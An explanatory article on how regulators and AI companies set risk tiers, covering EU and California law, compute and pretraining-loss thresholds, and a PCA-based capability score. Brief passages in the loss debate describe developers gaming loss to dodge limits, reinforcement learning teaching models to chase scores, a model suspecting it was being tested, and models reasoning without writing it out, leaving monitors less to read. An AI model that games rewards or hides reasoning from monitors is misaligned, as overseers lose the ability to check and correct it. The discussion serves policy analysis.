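# Setting risk tiers for AI systems by capability and deployment scope

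## What a tiering scheme decides and what it is made of

A risk tier is a class of AI systems that carry the same duties. Governments, AI companies and independent evaluators sort systems into tiers, and the higher tiers carry stricter duties. The maker of a simple chatbot may only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, while the maker of one of the most advanced models may have to test it for dangerous abilities, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents to a regulator. A system's tier usually depends on some mix of how capable it is, how many people it reaches and how sensitive its uses are.

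An AI system is what people use, and the model is its trained core, such as a large language model. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU's AI law explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. One model can therefore be part of many systems, only some of which are harmless.

### Why sort at all

If a regulator imposed the same duties on every AI system, they would be either too heavy for a two-person start-up or too light to do much about the most dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, argues that obligations should match the risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and innovation does not stall. Other fields have long worked this way. US law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue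 from certain record-keeping, and it puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

Regulators also have limited attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the US government is short of technical expertise, so overly broad regulation draws its few experts away from the systems that most need their attention.

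Any tiering scheme will put some systems in the wrong tier, because risk mostly rises gradually while the line between tiers is sharp, and because the quantity used to draw the line is only a proxy for danger. A missed case is a system that belongs in the higher tier but is left out of it. A likely example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a California bill (vetoed that month) that covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A false alarm is a system that is placed in the higher tier but doesn't belong there, such as an unremarkable later model that crosses the same line because computing has become cheap.

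Whether o1-mini was a missed case depends on which harms one is worried about. Coding skill matters a good deal for the risk of cyberattacks and much less for the risk of unfair hiring.

### The parts of a scheme

Any scheme starts from a harm to prevent. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't specify who is harmed or what kind of harm counts. SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Much of the AI Act deals with less dramatic harms, such as losing a loan or a job because of a faulty score.

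A tiering scheme also needs a unit, the thing it sorts. Suppose a software firm builds a language model into a tool for ranking job applications, and an employer buys the tool. A legislator could sort the model, the tool, the employer's deployment of it, or the company that trained the model. Those who favour sorting uses argue that it leaves developers free to experiment, while those who favour sorting models reply that their approach keeps the paperwork with a few developers and spares the many users. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise both approaches. They argue that duties on users discourage people from adopting AI, which burdens developers anyway. They also argue that a model's own properties explain less and less of what a system can do, since much of its ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used while it works on an answer.

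Their alternative is to sort developers, for example by yearly spending on AI research. That would also cover risks not tied to a single model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an insider. The California working group is warier of company-level thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a hugely influential model, and a threshold based on headcount would miss such firms while catching large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The two positions are closer than they look, though, because the objection is to the customary measures of company size, which don't include spending on AI research.

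An indicator is the quantity that someone measures to place the unit in a tier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* groups the candidates into four families:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, in money or in computation;
- properties of the model itself, chiefly its test results;
- its impact once people use it.

The working group advises that the purpose should determine the indicator by default. Headcount or revenue is enough if the aim is to shelter small firms, but if the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, the indicator should be a test of that skill.

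Capability is what a system can do when given a task, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. Evaluators cannot observe capability directly, so they use a capability battery, a fixed set of tests that they run and score the same way for every system. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) describes a battery for the EU that would weight the results of many tests and compare the outcome with that of a named reference model.

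Impact has two parts, reach and use sensitivity. Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a system or feel its effects. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Use sensitivity is the amount of harm that an error or misuse can do in a given setting. A model that misjudges someone's taste in films does little harm, but the same model misjudging a job applicant may deprive that person of a livelihood. Researchers led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy argued in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that wide use alone can make a model well behind the most advanced ones a source of harm to society, as CADE reports in *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. They count only people who interact with the model directly, which would exclude the job applicant.

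Practical constraints complicate the advice to let the purpose decide. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run before the run begins, but has test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. A duty to handle training data with care cannot sensibly depend on a user count that arrives a year later. It also matters whether outsiders can check the figure. The California working group cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

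A threshold turns the indicator into a decision, because a unit that measures above it faces more scrutiny than one below it. A scheme with several indicators also needs a rule for combining them. Each condition joined by "and" removes some false alarms but lets some missed cases through, and joining conditions with "or" has the reverse effect. SB 1047 in its final form used "and", so training had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost at least $100 million in computing. Legislators added the cost condition because critics expected ordinary models to pass the first threshold as prices fell. California's later law, as worded in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, also uses "and". It reserves the label "large frontier developer" for a company that trains a frontier model and has, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

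The remaining part is the duties themselves. Without them a tier is only a label.

### The two branches of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has all of these parts. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by the risk of their use. General-purpose models fit poorly into such a scheme because they have no single use. The Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter for these models before the law was published in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the result as a law that regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

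| Branch | Tier | What belongs there | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, by use | Unacceptable risk | Nine listed practices, such as social scoring | None: the practice is illegal |
| Systems, by use | High risk | Safety components of certain products; listed uses in eight sensitive areas | Risk management, logs, data quality, human oversight, registration in an EU database, instructions for those who deploy the system |
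| Systems, by use | Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes and similar | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-made content |
| Systems, by use | Minimal or no risk | Everything else | None; voluntary codes only |
| Models, by capability | General-purpose model | Models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
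| Models, by capability | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Models that match the most advanced ones (presumed above 10^25 operations of training), or that the Commission designates | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, model evaluation with adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Most systems fall into the bottom tier. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The estimate predates the boom in chatbots, which are now subject to transparency duties, so it is a poor guide to today's market.

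The two branches overlap. In the hiring example, the company behind the language model has the duties of the model branch. The firm that sells the ranking tool has the duties for a high-risk system, because recruitment is one of the sensitive areas. Amendments in 2026 postponed the start of these high-risk duties. If another firm builds the same model into a spelling checker, that product may carry no duties. A developer can also reduce its duties by releasing a model under a free and open-source license, because *Article 53* exempts such models from the first two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

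For the top tier of models, the law describes "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Read literally, this ranks models against each other and sets no fixed level of danger, so a model could stop meeting the description just because its rivals improved. A second definition, of systemic risk, makes the link to harm. It covers effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The extra duties in *Article 55* follow from this second definition and require a provider to assess and reduce such risks, wherever the model ranks.

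Providers have had to meet the duties for models since August 2025, with two more years' grace for models already on the market by then. The duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from the providers of the most advanced models, ask for access to a model in order to evaluate it, and require safety measures. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or have a model taken off the market. The Office prefers to start with talks and use these powers only if talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Even so, the formal phase began quickly, with the first official requests made on 24 August, according to Mätzler's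 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Tiers that companies set for themselves

AI companies were sorting their own models before these rules applied. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version, as GovAI describes it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The policy has the same parts as the public rules (harm, indicator, threshold and duties), but Anthropic sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite them. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons that May. Also in February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell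 short of its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such judgments had become harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like. The advocacy group ARI, which is campaigning for a federal law, charges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. A revised threshold is not always a weaker one. Anthropic's stated reason for the May revision was to track the danger more closely. But outsiders who think a company has set a threshold in the wrong place have no power to change it. GovAI counts these private schemes among the foundations of the AI Act and of California's and New York's laws on frontier AI.

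### The order of the work

Once the harm and the unit are settled, a parliament and a company go through much the same steps. They choose an indicator, and if it is capability, they build tests and check that the tests measure the ability in question. They set the threshold only after that check, because a threshold on a faulty test is exact but has no clear meaning. They also measure scope, meaning the system's reach and the sensitivity of its uses, though part of this has to wait until people are using the system. Then someone assigns the tier, and reassigns it when the system or its use changes. Finally, they count the harm from missed cases, the effort wasted on false alarms, and the money spent on the tests and duties.

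## Screening by training compute, pretraining loss and company size

Before any testing, a regulator can learn how much computation was used to train a model, how well the model predicted text after the first stage of training, and how much its developer earns or spends. These indicators cost little to collect. None of them measures what a finished model can do, so anyone who uses them to set a threshold has to know how far and how quickly each can diverge from capability.

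### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a language model learns to predict text piece by piece. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words), and the adjustable numbers inside the model are its parameters. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out the correction. The standard estimate is therefore

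C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N is the active fraction.

A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) illustrates the formula. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov's newer guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 operations. Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable from outside the company, but they put the models on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold.

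A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. They would need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach 10^26. Developers have to choose the model's size, the amount of text and the number of chips before training starts, so they can predict the total to within a modest error.

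Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Many also have older models write training text for newer ones. Numerical precision is a further complication, because chips run 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones (twice as fast on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin generation, by Nesov's account), but a plain count gives them equal weight.

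### The lines in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, and may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Compute therefore sets the default classification and who must argue against it, and the Commission can change the result in either direction. Under the Act's preamble, the total covers compute used for all work meant to raise the model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

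California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training such a model. The compliance firm Secure Privacy explains that the total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or material modification.

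Revenue then splits these developers into two tiers. Those that meet only the compute condition must publish a high-level transparency report. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to meet objections, according to another copy of the analysis (California Assembly, 2025), and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

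New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that bring it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois has since enacted its own statute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, groups the three statutes together as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

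### How a fixed line drifts

A given number of operations buys more capability every year, because researchers find better training methods, better data and better model designs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a level of capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after t years it takes

10^26 / 6^t

operations. That is 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement passes 10^25, the EU's line, after about 15 months. The result is sensitive to the rate, which nobody knows precisely. At threefold a year, the figure after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25, and at tenfold it would be 10^24. Even the slow version takes a model that once stood exactly on the American line almost down to the European one.

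Meanwhile, as computing prices fall, ordinary models cross the same compute threshold, so a threshold set in 2024 can eventually miss some dangerous models and cover some ordinary ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes both complaints in the dispute over SB 1047.

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. If legislators want to catch every model with a given dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models of the day, so if those models use ever more compute, the threshold may have to rise. Legislators cannot tell which correction is right until they decide whether the threshold should be based on a fixed level of danger or on a model's rank among current models.

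The drift was only a projection until December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many of the models had used considerably less.

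Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN reports from McCandlish's clarification. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not frontier models under California's definition, and the duties tied to releasing a frontier model did not apply to them. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the models might still have crossed California's threshold once the later stages were added.

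Anthropic probably remains covered. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded 10^26. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and the status appears to be permanent because the definition applies to anyone who "has trained" one. But a company whose models all stayed under 10^26 would have no obligations under SB 53, even if it had the best model in the world and billions in revenue, because revenue counts only for companies that have already met the compute condition.

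A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more of the Claude models. Anthropic has asked for that threshold for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic is therefore at least not seeking an exemption, since the rule it requests is likely to cover more of its own models. McCandlish also argues that relying on 10^26 alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower threshold because he says it would reach developers far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at around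 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That may be true of the very largest training runs, but it is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed about its training compute if it is meant to describe the frontier in general.

### Pretraining loss as an indicator

If better methods make compute a poor guide to capability, a natural remedy is to measure what the compute achieved. Pretraining loss does this for the first stage of training. Evaluators take text that the model has never seen and record the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average

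L = −(1/D) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

over the D tokens of the test text. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give zero. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e^L and can be read as the number of equally likely options among which the model is in effect choosing. A lower loss also means that the model could compress the text into less space, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better compression is what most advances in AI draw on.

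A November 2026 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. It also accounts for better pretraining methods automatically, so it avoids the drift that affects compute. Kaplan, who opposes using loss as a limit, agrees that it reflects capability far better than total training compute does.

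*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the newer pace, its successors would reach the 0.70 to 0.68 range in two and a half to four months, which leaves little time to negotiate a common limit above that range.

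The break in the trend rests on only 13 models and one set of test text, taken from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Another worry in the post is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without any change in ability.

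Improvement on indexes that combine many test scores into one number has not sped up as much as improvement in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a model that predicts text better may not yet turn each extra token of reasoning into a better answer. METR offers this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Whatever the cause, a fall of 0.05 in loss seems to have corresponded to different gains in capability at different times, which complicates setting a fixed threshold in units of loss.

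Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a higher score means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
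|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, a false alarm, and let the stronger o3 through. Scores also rose by more than ten points across three Claude releases with the same loss. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, but this does not affect the argument, which compares models only within each company.

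Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress in OpenAI's models during the years when they gained the ability to reason.

The losses in the table can't be used to set a common limit, because the companies used different test texts and a loss has meaning only relative to the text and how it is split into tokens. OpenAI's losses lie between 0.7 and 1 and Anthropic's between 0.2 and 0.35, but this doesn't show that Claude is the better predictor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Mowshowitz would settle at first for comparing each company's models with their own predecessors, which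 would reveal an acceleration but wouldn't give regulators a single limit for all companies.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model has learned. The damage need not last through reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look weak on a capability index, by contrast, a company must sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this at once, and could retrain the model briefly to reveal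 what the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time, where it may be unclear whether anyone is gaming the measure.

The remaining objection concerns how developers would respond to a limit. Kaplan expects them to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, and considers this the more dangerous route because a flaw in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan cites misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most inclined to suspect that it was being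 tested. The comparison suggests that a stronger pretrained model behaves better after similar post-training, but it supports only half of the claim because it doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also concedes that stronger pretraining has its own danger, since models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

Larsen and colleagues share several of these worries but still support a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement. They reason that outsiders would notice flagrant cheating, that developers could amend the standard, and that an imperfect limit is better than none. They worry more about methods that developers would discover but not use while the limit held. Capability could jump if the limit lapsed or someone stole those methods.

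Pachocki and Kaplan are arguing about a ceiling, and an indicator can meet a lower standard if it only sets a tier threshold. A developer who crosses a threshold takes on extra duties but can continue, so the push towards heavy reinforcement learning should be weaker. The other two defects remain, because a loss threshold would still have put GPT-4.5 in a higher tier than o3, and a developer wanting to avoid the duties could still spoil the measurement with little effort. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

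### Keeping compute as a first filter

The evidence against compute is a reason not to use it alone, at a fixed value, to decide a model's final tier. A first filter only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, and for that compute has three advantages over loss. It is available before the model exists, it means roughly the same thing at every company apart from differences in precision, and it is hard to game. To lower the count, a developer must use fewer operations, which makes a weaker model unless the developer also finds a better method. Such improvements in method cause the drift.

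Compute also remains scarce, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research because developers need vast amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A hobbyist's model trained with 10^21 operations is a hundred thousand times below Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26, and no plausible gain in efficiency would close that gap within a few years. The filter can therefore clear most models without testing.

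A missed case at this stage is worse than a false alarm, because nobody examines a model that the filter has cleared, while a harmless model can be removed from the higher tier after testing. This is a reason to set the compute threshold low and to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If a legislator wanted the capability that took 10^26 operations in December 2026 to stay covered, and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^25 by about March 2028 and to 2.8 × 10^24 by the end of that year. The EU's rebuttable presumption suits such a filter better than California's definition, which gives officials no way to add a capable model that falls below the threshold.

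The main weakness of screening by training compute is that the figure is hard to check. Laboratories keep it secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted a commercial cost in revealing even an upper bound. Outside estimates of Anthropic's compute, including Nesov's first guess, had mostly been too high. A regulator therefore has to rely on what developers report or inspect their records. Some proposals for international agreements would instead monitor large computing clusters directly. backslashN points out that this becomes harder if frontier models need less compute than everyone had assumed, because smaller, less conspicuous clusters would be enough.

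### Company size and spending

A threshold based on company size avoids several of these difficulties. Revenue appears in audited accounts and doesn't depend on which operations someone counts, and a company can't fall below the threshold by training more efficiently. The duties can also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. This matters more than it used to because, in late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were clearly stronger than any they sold.

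Anthropic's disclosure adds to the case for sorting developers by their yearly spending on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had already proposed. Kaplan's account of where compute now goes fits that proposal well. If the experiments behind a better method use a large share of a company's compute, the count for any one training run leaves that share out, but a measure of total research spending or total research compute would include it. Such a measure would make it easy to place a company that spent billions on research but trained every model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

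Revenue is a cruder measure than spending. A laboratory living on investors' money can train a powerful model before it has sold anything, and because California looks at revenue from the previous calendar year, its rule can take up to a year to cover a fast-growing company. Conversely, a large firm may have huge revenues from other businesses and only a modest AI team. California deals with such firms by also requiring the compute condition, but this brings back the problem of drift, because the revenue test can then catch only developers that the compute threshold also catches. Legislators could fix this by letting either high AI spending or high compute place a developer in the tier, though this would produce more false alarms.

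Spending is hard to compare because someone must decide what counts as AI research. A carmaker developing driver assistance and a laboratory training general-purpose models might report similar sums. DeepSeek showed that small firms can build on published methods, and such firms might spend little and still produce an important model. A regulator also can't use company-level indicators such as size to decide which of a company's models to examine first. Anthropic, for example, sells small, cheap models alongside its strongest ones.

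## Choosing the tests and combining them into one capability score

A model that crosses the compute threshold must still be tested for capability. This means choosing the tests and combining a few percentage scores into one figure that a regulator can compare with a capability threshold. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, covers both steps. The proposal does not bind the Commission, but it includes a complete formula and the data, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

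### Which tests go into the battery

Researchers call a standard test a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues would include a benchmark in the battery if it meets five conditions:

- Researchers already accept it. More than a hundred citations would be a sign of this, as would regular use in developers' own comparisons.
- It measures a general ability, or covers a skill that the rest of the battery misses.
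- It isn't saturated. A test counts as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.
- The questions are public, so that developers can run the test themselves.
- It is cheap, which means roughly no more than $1,000 in fees and three days of work for one skilled person.

The saturation condition is lenient. A test still qualifies if the three best models all score 97%, although it can hardly distinguish between them. Many tests contain questions with wrong answer keys, so scores can stop improving well below 100%, and the proposal lets the regulator lower the official ceiling to allow for this. Public questions end up in training data, so the regulator might keep some hidden questions in reserve.

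The suggested basket has six tests. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a well-known set of mathematics problems. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short computer programs. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. The agent fixes bugs in real software in SWE-bench Verified and does machine-learning engineering in MLE-bench. Agent tests are expensive, so the proposal uses only 50 of the 500 SWE-bench problems and a "lite" version of MLE-bench.

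Testing conditions affect scores, so the proposal fixes them as well. On the question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step and sees no worked examples. It takes each of these tests except MMLU-Pro three times, and its score is the average. Agents get a command line, Python and a tool for editing files. Hobbhahn and colleagues only need to know how models compare, so they don't try to bring out each model's best performance.

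### Principal component analysis

The proposal's worked example covers 33 models and the first four tests, so it contains no agent tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the four scores using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarising many correlated measurements in a few numbers.

PCA is easiest to picture with two tests. Each model is a point on a graph, with its score on one test on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. PCA finds the line along which the cloud is longest and replaces each model's two scores with its position along that line. This discards the model's distance from the line, which reflects being unusually good at one of the tests. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the line captures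 90% of the variation.

With four tests the cloud has four dimensions, but the procedure is the same:

1. List the models in rows and the tests in columns.
2. From each score x, subtract the column's average m and divide by the column's spread s, so that a test with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the four weights w (with squares that add up to one) that make the weighted sum of these standardised scores differ as much as possible between models. This set of weights is the first principal component.
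4. Give each model the score Σ w × (x − m) / s, adding over the four tests.

Since m, s and w stay fixed afterwards, the sum simplifies to

Score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

where P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with average results on all four tests gets zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it lie closest together. After standardising, the four tests count almost equally, with shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 23%.

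The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the table, and the next two for 18% and 6%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first as general capability. A score based on it alone discards nearly a third of the variation between models, including cases where a model is much better at one kind of task than at others.

### GPT-4o as the reference model

The formula ranks models but doesn't say how high is high enough. The proposal leaves that choice to the regulator, who names a model on the border of the top tier and uses its score as the threshold. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues pick GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Its score is

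2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

or 0.993 with unrounded weights. The table below gives the 14 models that reached 65% on MMLU-Pro, plus DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| o1-mini | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.880 | 0.939 | 2.525 |
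| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.763 | 0.611 | 0.715 | 0.860 | 2.099 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.684 | 0.535 | 0.614 | 0.823 | 1.337 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| **GPT-4o (threshold)** | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | **0.993** |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
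| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.688 | 0.439 | 0.492 | 0.817 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.694 | 0.444 | 0.377 | 0.811 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.682 | 0.343 | 0.368 | 0.744 | −0.023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

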